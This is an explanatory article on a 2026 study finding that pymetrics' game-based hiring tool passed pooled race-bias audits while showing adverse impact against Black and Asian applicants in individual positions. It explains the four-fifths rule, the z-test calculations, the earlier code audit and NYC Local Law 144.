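# AI hiring tools that pass bias audits and still disadvantage Black and Asian applicants: the 2026 Stanford study

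## What a bias audit of a hiring tool measures

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities reported on a commercial hiring tool from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The tool met the usual US fairness threshold for race when the researchers combined all its recommendations. But when they examined each position separately, about one in ten showed adverse impact, the regulators' term for a large and statistically significant gap, against Black applicants, and about one in twenty showed it against Asian applicants.

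*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), announced the paper on 26 May 2026. The trade publication Human Resources Director (HCAMag) covered it on 19 June in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an article about tools that pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. The researchers presented the paper on 27 June in Montréal at FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness.

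Both results come from the same records and the same formulas. The only difference is which applications go into each calculation.

### Between the application and the interview

A screening tool assesses applicants before the employer chooses whom to interview. The employer sends applicants to the vendor's platform, where they complete an assessment such as a game or a recorded video. The vendor's model scores the assessment, and a cutoff determines which label the score receives. At pymetrics, scores ran from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 became "recommend". Some clients saw up to five tiers, but Bommasani and colleagues used the two basic labels, as pymetrics does when it publishes results.

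The tool marked about 42% of applications "do not recommend". The label is officially only advice, but Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a rejection, reasoning that no recruiter can read thousands of files by hand. The average position in their data drew 2,404 applications. Their assumption is safer for large postings than for small ones. Earlier research they cite found that employers with fewer applications to handle shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18 to 31% of the time.

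Volume is the main reason employers buy these tools. Google received more than 3 million applications for about 20,000 roles in 2024, or about 150 per role, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. Vendors also promise that software will be less prejudiced than a tired recruiter. About 90% of US employers now use some form of automated screening, and many of them buy it from the same few firms. By May 2023, one vendor, HireVue, counted over 60% of the Fortune 100 among its users. The term "monocultures" in the paper's title refers to many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms.

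Buying from a vendor also changes which applicants an audit groups together. A vendor has applicants to many companies in one database, and the easiest audit to run covers all of them. An employer checking its own hiring would have little reason to combine its warehouse applicants with another company's applicants for financial analyst jobs.

### Selection rates, ratios and the z-test

A bias audit of this kind needs three facts about each application: the position, the applicant's racial group (or sex, or another category the auditor wants to compare) and whether the tool recommended the applicant. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applications that the tool recommends. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30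 / 0.50, or 0.60.

The usual threshold for the impact ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which federal agencies adopted to judge all kinds of employment tests, including pencil-and-paper ones. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Because it compares the rates at which groups are recommended, it can miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool recommends most applicants. A tool that recommends 95% of one group and 77% of another has an impact ratio of 0.81 and passes, though it turns down the second group more than four times as often.

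A ratio also carries no information about how many people stand behind it. Suppose ten people from each group apply, and the tool recommends five from one and three from the other. The ratio is 0.60, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. So there is a second condition, statistical significance, which Bommasani and colleagues make exact with a two-sample z-test. Say the group of interest has $n_1$ applicants, of whom the tool recommends $x_1$, and the most-selected group has $n_2$, of whom it recommends $x_2$. Their selection rates are then $r_1 = x_1/n_1$ and $r_2 = x_2/n_2$. The first step is to compute the selection rate of the two groups taken together:

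$$r = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The second is to divide the gap between the groups by the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both had the same underlying rate:

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{r(1-r) \cdot \frac{n_1 + n_2}{n_1 n_2}}}$$

The result, z, is negative for the group selected less often, so the test uses its absolute value. The threshold is 1.96, which chance alone would reach or exceed about one time in twenty. In the example with ten applicants per group, z is about −0.9, so its absolute value is well below the threshold.

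Statistical significance without the ratio is an equally poor guide, because almost any difference is significant in a large enough dataset. With 50,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 49%, z is about −3.2, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only one percentage point, and the impact ratio is 0.98. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use the term *adverse impact* only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is beyond 1.96. Under the guidelines, regulators have more discretion. They can also treat a gap smaller than the four-fifths line as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and may discount a larger gap if it is based on small numbers.

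### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against employment discrimination. The plainest violation is unequal treatment, such as turning someone away because she is Black. Unequal effect occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everybody but the rule excludes one group far more than another. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds, a rule that doesn't mention sex but mostly affects women.

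*Disparate impact* is the legal theory under which such a neutral practice can be unlawful. It goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Adverse impact, despite the similar name, is only the statistical finding. It does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

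A bias audit measures only a tool's effect. It does not show what anyone intended, which features drive the score, or whether the people the tool rejected would have done the job badly. A tool can fail the audit even if it never receives an applicant's race, while picking people at random would usually pass.

The guidelines are fairly clear that the unit of analysis is the job. Employers with more than 100 staff should keep records for each job showing whether "the total selection process for that job" has an adverse impact, and should check at least once a year for every group that makes up 2% or more of the relevant labor force. Bommasani and colleagues rely on this passage. A *pooled audit* merges many positions, often at many employers, into one test, while a *position-level analysis* tests each position separately. The researchers call the pooled version "an improper, or at minimum an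 incomplete, interpretation" of guidance that regulators designed for catching discrimination by a single employer. Their example is a tool that recommends only men for doctor jobs and only women for nurse jobs. Its totals for men and women might match even though it discriminates in both jobs.

However, the guidelines refer to the "total selection process", and a screening tool is only one component of it. The tool's recommendations are not job offers. If the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, agencies will usually not take action over a single component. An employer whose screening tool has an impact ratio below 0.8 could in principle still make balanced hires if the later stages made up the difference. Records of recommendations cannot show whether that happened.

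The guidelines' future is in doubt. On 9 June 2026, two weeks after the paper came out, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the office objects that the guidelines create liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers toward decisions based on race. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims can still be brought. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review found no final rule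 yet. The federal government's personnel office has gone further and removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* expects this to have limited practical effect on private employers.

The four-fifths rule may therefore lose much of its official backing. It still works as a way to describe how a tool affects different groups, and pymetrics itself has accepted the EEOC standard as the relevant one.

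### How two failing jobs make a passing audit

Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In a version of this example with invented numbers, each job has 500 Black and 500 White applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less-selected group | Size of z |
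|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 (White) | 6.5 |
| Finance job | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 (Black) | 6.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |

For the finance job, 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the two groups are selected, so $r$ is 0.4. The denominator of the z formula is about 0.031, and the gap of 0.20 is about six and a half times that. The job fails on both conditions. So does the warehouse job, where White applicants are the less-selected group. The gap is 20 points in both jobs, but the ratios differ because the more-selected group's rate is higher in the warehouse job.

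The tool recommended 150 Black applicants for the finance job, but would have recommended 250 if it had selected them at the same rate as White applicants. This difference of 100 is the *shortfall*. The audit shows no disparity when it pools the finance and warehouse applications, because the tool favored Black applicants for the warehouse job. The pooled shortfall is therefore zero, even though the warehouse recommendations don't help Black applicants for the finance job.

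Bana told HCAMag that this is "roughly the pattern we found", but the example is more extreme than the data. It needs a second job where the tool disadvantages White applicants, and only about one position in two hundred in the study showed adverse impact against them. Pooling can hide a disparity even without such a job. If the finance job is pooled with nine others of the same size in which the tool recommends exactly half of each group, the pooled selection rate is 48% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.96, which passes comfortably, although the disparity within the finance job is unchanged.

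Pooling jobs can also make a tool fail an audit when no single job shows a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of each group's applicants for one job and 20% of each group's applicants for another. If 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. A vendor whose tool shows no disparity within any job therefore has its own reason to prefer testing each job separately.

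The drawback of separate tests is that each one includes fewer people. With selection rates of 50% and 30%, it takes about 47 applicants in each group for z to exceed 1.96. A position with 20 Black applicants could have the same gap as the finance job and go unflagged. When a job's numbers indicate adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the guidelines say regulators may consider a longer period, or how the same procedure performed "in similar circumstances elsewhere". Merged data can therefore legitimately supplement the results for similar jobs with few applicants. That allowance is hard to extend to a single average across warehouse and finance jobs at 156 companies.

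## The pymetrics screening games and the 2021 audit of their code

The warehouse and finance applicants in the pymetrics records played much the same games, but different models scored their play. The company trained its models for particular roles at particular employers, and its policy was to test every model for racial disparities before using it on applicants. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether its software did this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reported in 2021 that the software had passed.

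Harver acquired pymetrics in 2022. It did not respond to a request for comment on the Stanford study, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### From game play to a score

Each applicant plays twelve core games, which pymetrics adapted from published psychology experiments. Nobody wins or loses; the software records how people play and converts this into 64 numbers, called features. A balloon-popping game, for instance, is supposed to measure risk tolerance and produces 13 features. Other games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. Some clients add four more games that test numerical and logical reasoning. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the Stanford study, explained to Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that older screening tests asked applicants to describe their own personalities,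 and that the founders of pymetrics thought behavior would be a better guide.

Before the tool can score anyone, pymetrics needs examples of the people an employer wants. One of its job analysts asks the client how it measures performance in the job. The client then has employees in that job play the games, and the high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, become the *in group*. For comparison, pymetrics samples an *out group* from its database of past players, trying to approximate the people who might apply.

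To clean the data, pymetrics by default drops players who are missing more than two games, caps extreme values at a set limit and fills any remaining gaps with the feature's median. It then trains a support vector machine, a standard method for telling two groups apart. The method treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that separates the groups by the widest margin. Wilson and colleagues thought this was a reasonable choice for a problem with few features and few labeled examples.

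Nobody has rated how well the out group would do the job, and some of its members might be excellent at it. So the model learns how the employer's best current staff differ from players in general, and a high score means that an applicant plays like those staff. The model is far from perfect at separating the two groups. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern also wrote a report without pymetrics, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. In the one case they could examine with the company's data, the model had an AUC of 0.72, which means a random member of the in group would outscore a random member of the out group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

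Applicants who scored below the 50th percentile were usually "not recommended", those between the 50th and 70th were "recommended", and those above the 70th were "highly recommended". Clients could ask for different cut-offs.

### Searching for a model that passes

Pymetrics trains its models without using race or sex, then tests them on a third set of people it calls the *bias group*. This group typically contains over 10,000 past players who answered an optional survey about their sex and race, selected so that each racial group is equally represented. The company runs a candidate model on these players and computes the impact ratio.

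Pymetrics debiases by choosing among models. The data scientist first sees which features correlate with race or sex and can remove the worst by hand. A program then looks for the combination of features that predicts best with the least bias, using a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising combinations at each step and builds on those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature separates the in group well but Black players tend to score low on it. A model with that feature might have an impact ratio of 0.74, and only a slightly less accurate model without it, with a ratio of 0.83, could be used.

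During the search, the program checks the impact ratio at the 70th percentile. The finished model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. In the case the auditors studied most closely, the chosen model used 44 of the 64 features. If the search finds no acceptable model, the job analyst and the client reconsider which employees count as high performers, and pymetrics deploys no model until one passes.

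Whether a model clears the threshold matters much more than how far it clears it. The company's technical brief, which Wilson and colleagues quote, calls bias testing "a threshold measurement" and tells data scientists to pick the least biased model only when the models predict equally well. Under this rule, a model with an impact ratio of 0.81 would be chosen over one at 0.95 if it were slightly more accurate. There may be a legal motive for stopping at the threshold. The joint paper explains why pymetrics did not test combinations such as Black women, and notes that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could invite a legal dispute.

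### Five questions about the code

The Northeastern team signed its contract in March 2020 and did the work that summer. It spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client projects. Pymetrics had drawn five of those seven at random from the previous six months, and a sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. The team spent most of its time on the seventh, the only one that came with its data.

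This was unusually deep access. When the video-interview vendor HireVue hired auditors, they reviewed documents, tried the product and interviewed people without examining its code, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022). There was also no agreed standard for what such an audit should include, as The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported, so the team had to define its own scope with the company. It settled on five questions:

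1. *Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the manuals describe?* It does, for two sexes and five racial categories.
2. *Do the models use race or sex as an input?* They don't, and the team found no overt stand-ins such as zip codes.
3. *Could a dishonest client get a biased model through?* The team fed the software doctored in groups, for example with too many White men. Every route through the code led to the bias test. Either the search failed to find an acceptable model, or it found one that passed.
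4. *Could a careless or dishonest employee do it?* The software would not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered reasonable protection.
5. *Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test?* The team found a possible problem here, though one too small to change the outcome.

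That problem was missing data, which tended to be more common among Black players, so the software filled in more of their results with the overall median. To see how much this mattered, the team deleted some values from complete records and tried seven ways of estimating them, of which the median did worst. But when the team filled the gaps in the bias group by better methods and retested the chosen model, its impact ratios hardly changed, and it still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. The team also trained new models on the better data. One had a higher impact ratio at strict cut-offs, but it correctly identified only 68% of the in group, compared with 75% for the original.

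The same analysis also found significantly different feature values in 18% to 33% of the comparisons between racial groups, depending on the statistical test. These differences are more relevant to the later findings, and the search has to work around them, whatever their cause.

Wilson and colleagues were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", but spelled out its limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the impact ratio as the measure of fairness. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Christo Wilson, who led the team, told HR Brew that he didn't feel qualified to do so: "I'm not a cognitive scientist." They also did not audit the checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants after a model went live.

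Within those limits the evidence is good. The auditors read the code, tried to break it and watched a data scientist build a model from start to finish. The main weakness is the sample. They reviewed seven projects, only one with its data, which is strong evidence about the standard procedure but little evidence about how hundreds of client models turned out.

### Who paid for the audit, and who wrote it up

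Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three installments. It could read any publication 30 days in advance, have proprietary details removed and start fixing any problems the team had found, so that the report could mention the fixes. It could not edit the findings or stop the team from publishing them. The contract, budget and final report are public on Northeastern's *Algorithm Audits* page. At the company's request, the report leaves out its section on how pymetrics trains its models. The public version is in the joint paper, which has four authors from Northeastern and four from pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli.

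The main published criticism came a year later at FAccT, the conference that had accepted the paper. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, used the audit as their leading example of research with a conflict of interest. The company had funded the work, limited its scope and put its own staff on the author list. Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Reviewers did not see authors' names and may not have known about the funding, because the conference did not yet require full funding disclosure at that stage.

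Young and colleagues accept that the result might have been the same under another arrangement. They are partly concerned about which results get published. They point out that in medicine, company-funded trials can each be rigorous while the published record as a whole still favors the sponsors. They doubt that anyone would have submitted this paper if the tool had failed. They also object that pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", and that the four-fifths rule is a very narrow idea of fairness.

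Others doubted that such work should be called an audit. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-certification group ForHumanity, told HR Brew that reports like those for pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig". The FAccT conference took some notice of the dispute, listing the paper by Young and colleagues among the writing it considered when it reviewed its sponsorship policy (FAccT, 2023).

The auditors had already argued in the original paper that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few academics or journalists could afford to do them, and the graduate students involved would be working for nothing. The money went to the university as a grant, which was paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The team didn't tell pymetrics which tests it would run. According to the paper, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or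 alter the audit's methods or results.

The contract resolves part of the criticism, since pymetrics had no power to suppress a bad result. It doesn't resolve the concern about selection. The original plan was a report for the company's clients, and the two sides agreed on a joint paper only after the audit was over. If the tool had failed, the team could still have published, but the chief executive seems very unlikely to have agreed to be an author.

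Even so, the audit's funding probably matters less to the 2026 findings than its scope. An unpaid team asking the same five questions about the same code would probably have reached the same answers, and would have known just as little about how applicants to real jobs fared. A buyer who sees the word "audited" is unlikely to distinguish between checking the code and checking what happened to applicants. Bana told Smith that she had expected the pymetrics algorithms to be an example of best practice. She said that when a product has been audited, "you tend to take that finding at face value".

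### Why a model can pass the test and fail in use

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed recommendations from December 2018 to December 2022, which includes the summer of the audit. If pymetrics followed its own policy, the models used for the positions with adverse impact had first passed the bias-group test. The study does not establish why those models still produced adverse impact. The possible explanation below is based on how the system was built and uses invented numbers.

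The most obvious explanation is that the applicants for a particular job differ from the players in the bias group. The impact ratio depends on which Black and White players are tested. Including equal numbers of each race does not change the ratio by itself, because it compares the rates at which each race is recommended. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the White players in the bias group and 44% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.88. A bank then uses the model, and its White applicants happen to play more like the bank's current staff than White players in general do. If the model recommends 60% of them and still 44% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.73, even though the model and the cut-off are the same.

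The bias group could easily have differed from a job's applicants. The company matched the two by language and platform but only occasionally by region, and about 40% of the players came from the United States. The bias group also included only people who had chosen to answer the survey. Wilson and colleagues could not directly audit whether the group was representative, but they saw an internal pymetrics study of four clients in which willingness to answer was similar across racial groups. This gave some reassurance about the survey but could not show that past players resembled the next applicants to a given job.

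In the 2026 data, 555 models served 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model. A single passing test result therefore had to hold for several sets of applicants.

Moving the cut-off can cause a failure even if the applicants match the bias group exactly. Imagine two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.18 standard deviations apart:

| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group recommended | Lower-scoring group recommended | Impact ratio |
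|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.87 |
| 70th percentile | 33.1% | 26.9% | 0.81 |
| 80th percentile | 22.5% | 17.5% | 0.78 |

This model passes at both of the points that pymetrics tests and fails at a stricter one. The same gap between two groups' scores produces a larger proportional difference in their pass rates as the cut-off rises. Not every model will fail at a stricter cut-off, since the one that the auditors studied passed at the 80th percentile. But an employer that interviews only the top tier of applicants is in effect using a stricter cut-off than "recommend". Clients could also ask pymetrics to change the test itself, even to replace the four-fifths rule with another standard, and Wilson and colleagues made no claims about customized models.

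A model that narrowly clears the 0.8 threshold can also fall below it by chance when real people apply. Suppose a model's long-run rates for a job's applicants are 50% for White and 42% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. If 200 people from each group apply, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 about a third of the time. With a long-run ratio of 0.95, that would happen only about 5% of the time. The margin is also thinner than it looks because the search uses the same bias group to choose the features and test the result. Among many candidate models, some will clear 0.8 partly because they happen to suit the players in that group, and that luck won't carry over to new people.

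The company knew that testing its models before deployment was not enough. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) says that it also checks them frequently after deployment, because the applicant pool "can highly impact hiring flow". It told the auditors that it would withdraw and replace any model that failed. Wilson and colleagues did not audit these later checks but called them a reasonable safeguard against an unrepresentative bias group. These checks can find a problem only after the model has screened real applicants.

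The checks would also need to be done one job at a time. The company's own 2019 guide to fairness testing starts by restricting the data to a single position and location, and ends by repeating the calculation for every other combination. On real applicants, this would be a position-level analysis, but the results that pymetrics researchers later published were pooled.

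## The pooled audits that the tool passed

In 2023, researchers at pymetrics published impact ratios for real applicants. Twenty-six North American employers had commissioned models for 60 jobs over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. Finance companies accounted for 40% of the models, and the most common roles were in business and financial operations or office support. The models scored about 400,000 candidates, or roughly 7,000 per job. The researchers counted anyone above the 50th percentile as recommended. They knew candidates' race and sex from a voluntary exit survey, which 85% of candidates answered on average.

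The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. Candidates who asked for an adapted version of the games because of color blindness, dyslexia or ADHD did at least as well as everyone else. The researchers concluded that models built to limit unequal effects also limit them in use.

### An average over many jobs

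Bommasani and colleagues say this analysis reported only aggregate results, regardless of position or employer. That fairly describes what the company published, which was broken down no further than job family. But the researchers who ran the analysis did have a result for every job, because they calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, weighting them by minority applicants.

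This method is better than merging all the applications into one calculation, because it can't produce a false gap when Black and White candidates apply for different jobs. But high ratios can still offset low ones.

The researchers also gave the standard deviation of the ratios, which allows a rough estimate of how many models were below the four-fifths line. For Black candidates it was 0.10, so a ratio of 0.80 is 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 10% of the models, or five of the 52 in that comparison, would be below 0.80. For Hispanic candidates the standard deviation was 0.04, and the same estimate gives practically none.

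The real distribution may not have been a bell curve, and the weighting complicates the estimate. Some of the low ratios might not have been statistically significant. Still, 10% is close to the share of positions where the Stanford team later found adverse impact against Black applicants. The two datasets probably overlap, because the company's 18 months fall within the Stanford data's four years. So the company's reassuring average and the Stanford result could easily both be right.

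The analysis compared Black and Hispanic candidates with White candidates but reported no ratio for Asian candidates, although Asian applicants were the largest racial group among those who gave their race in the Stanford data. The Black-White comparison also left out eight of the 60 models, because Black candidates made up less than 2% of applicants for the corresponding jobs.

### What New York City requires

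The company published those results voluntarily, but since July 2023 employers in New York City have been legally required to publish similar results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which characteristics it will assess.

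Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having an audit, but in practice a vendor can commission one audit and its clients can link to it.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The department, which enforces the law, based them on the federal guidelines. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, get their own ratio. If a tool produces only a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the source of the data and the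 number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

The rule has no pass mark. One of the department's own examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. For Asian women it is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The groups are small, with 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, but the department doesn't comment on the ratios or the sample sizes. An employer that publishes these figures has met the audit requirement and may use the tool. Local Law 144 requires only the test and its publication, though a rejected candidate could still sue under other discrimination laws.

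A commenter in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* raised the opposite objection to this design, that an audit based solely on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias.

### How the rule lets vendors pool

An audit has to use records of how the tool treated real candidates, if enough exist. Under the rule, those records "may be from one or more employers or employment agencies that use the AEDT" (automated employment decision tool). An employer can rely on other companies' records only if it has never used the tool or has also given the auditor its own records.

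The exception for new users is hard to avoid, since an employer that has never used a tool has no results to test. Pooling is also defensible when an employer has only a few months of data. But the department gives the example of an employer that has used a tool for three years and has enough data of its own for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. This employer may still post an audit based on many companies' applicants, as long as it hands over its three years of records.

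The rule does not require the auditor to report an employer's results separately. Suppose an employer has 5,000 applicants and an impact ratio of 0.70, while the vendor's other clients have 400,000 applicants and a ratio of 0.95. Adding the 5,000 applicants will hardly change the pooled ratio. The employer can publish either its own ratio or the vendor's pooled one, and will probably prefer the pooled one because it is higher.

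The department also works through an example with pooled data. An employer wants to use a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews for one job posting, and asks the vendor for an audit. The vendor gives an independent auditor its records from multiple employers. The tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, the lowest for any racial group. When the auditor combines race and sex, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for a group of just 17 Native American women.

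The gap between Black and White applicants in this example has a z-score of about 2.6 on the test that Bommasani and colleagues use, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule does not require that test. More importantly, the department never breaks the figures down by job or employer. The employer had one job posting, but the audit covered everyone the vendor had data on, so readers could not tell from it how the tool treated people applying for similar jobs.

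Bommasani and colleagues say the example "appears to indicate all the data should be merged together", and that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between aggregate and position-level ratios. They are right to hedge, because other wording suggests calculating ratios for each position. The rule defines a selection rate using the number of people in a group "who applied for a position", in the singular, and the department says its calculations are consistent with the federal guidelines, which call for records on each job. The required calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor could add a table for each position, but a vendor that follows the city's worked example doesn't need to pay for one.

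### BABL AI's audit of the 2024 applicants

Harver now sells the pymetrics games as its Soft Skills Platform. In July 2025, the Iowa auditing firm BABL AI completed an audit of the platform for Local Law 144. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which the bank Standard Chartered hosts on its website, contains a short explanation of the results, followed by the full report.

The data cover people who applied in 2024. As in the company's earlier analysis, a score above the 50th percentile counted as a recommendation. These are the results for the four largest racial groups:

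| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,908 | 59.0% | 1.000 |
| White | 63,086 | 57.1% | 0.967 |
| Hispanic | 15,030 | 54.2% | 0.918 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 53.9% | 0.914 |

Women had a ratio of 0.992 compared with men. Among race and sex combinations, Hispanic men had the lowest published ratio, at 0.917. The gap between Black and Asian applicants is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size (z of nearly 12), but it is only about five percentage points. On these figures the tool comfortably meets the four-fifths rule.

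BABL AI left out the ratios for three smaller groups, as the city allows when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pooled audit, such a group can still be large. One of the three, applicants of two or more races, had 2,440 people, slightly more than the total number of applications to an average position in the Stanford data. The published selection rates imply a ratio of 0.89 for that group and higher ratios for the other two, so the omission doesn't hide a problem here.

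The missing data on race are a bigger weakness. The platform assessed 474,711 people, but the race of 317,513 of them was unknown, so the racial comparison covers only about a third of applicants. If Black applicants who gave their race did better than those who didn't, the true ratios could be quite different, and the published figures can't show whether they did. The Stanford data have much the same problem, with race missing for about 60% of applicants.

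BABL AI gave a "PASS" in all three parts of the audit: disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Harver had run the bias tests itself in June 2025. BABL AI then reviewed documents, interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data, much as a financial auditor checks accounts a company has prepared. But in the city's worked example, the auditor does the calculation. BABL AI's lead auditors hold certificates from ForHumanity, whose head had dismissed the 2021 audit as consulting.

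The verdict means that Harver's testing and paperwork met BABL AI's criteria. These are stricter than the city's in some ways, since they require significance tests and an estimate of the uncertainty in each ratio. But Harver would not automatically have failed if a ratio had been below 0.8. It would have had to provide "a justification based on the potential sources of such outcome". None of the published ratios was that low, so Harver didn't need one.

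BABL AI also lists what the audit did not do, including that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'", and takes no position on whether Local Law 144 covers the platform. In the explanation at the front of the document, pymetrics is much less careful. It writes that the audit found compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". An applicant who reads only the first few pages will see an assurance that the auditor explicitly declined to give.

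The report contains no results for any single position, employer or model. Each applicant's percentile comes from the model for that job, and the published tables combine applicants across all the models. The audit criteria require results by race, by sex and by the two together, but not by job. Harver may have checked individual jobs internally, as pymetrics said it did in the past, but it published nothing from such checks.

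The audit's published totals can't rule out substantial failures in individual jobs. Suppose that a tenth of the Black applicants in 2024 applied for jobs where the models recommended 40% of Black applicants and 57% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the models recommended 61% of the other Black applicants, the overall rate for Black applicants would still be 59%, still the highest of any group in the table. This example doesn't show that such jobs existed.

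The audit also tested only the default cut-off, though this may matter less than the lack of position-level results. If each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, moving the cut-off to the 70th percentile would lower the ratio for Asian applicants from 0.91 to about 0.87, which still passes. Like the audit's other results, though, this ratio is an average across all jobs.

White applicants were ahead in the pooled comparison in the Stanford data, which end in December 2022, while Black applicants were ahead in BABL AI's data, which begin in January 2024. In between, Harver may have improved its models or gained and lost clients, or Black applicants may have applied to different jobs. Any of these changes could move the pooled rates. The 2024 audit therefore can't refute the Stanford study's finding about individual positions in earlier years, and the study can't show that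 any position had adverse impact in 2024.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

Harver's clients had an audit to post, but most employers in the city appear not to have posted anything. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. In January 2024, Cornell University researchers reported that they had found published audits from 18 of the 391 employers they checked, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The published audits often took time and effort to find on company websites, which makes them less useful to someone deciding whether to apply.

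PYMNTS goes too far in saying that only these 18 employers "complied", because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the department's rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can decide that it doesn't have to publish an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, is exempt from it or doesn't use such tools, a situation researchers call "null compliance".

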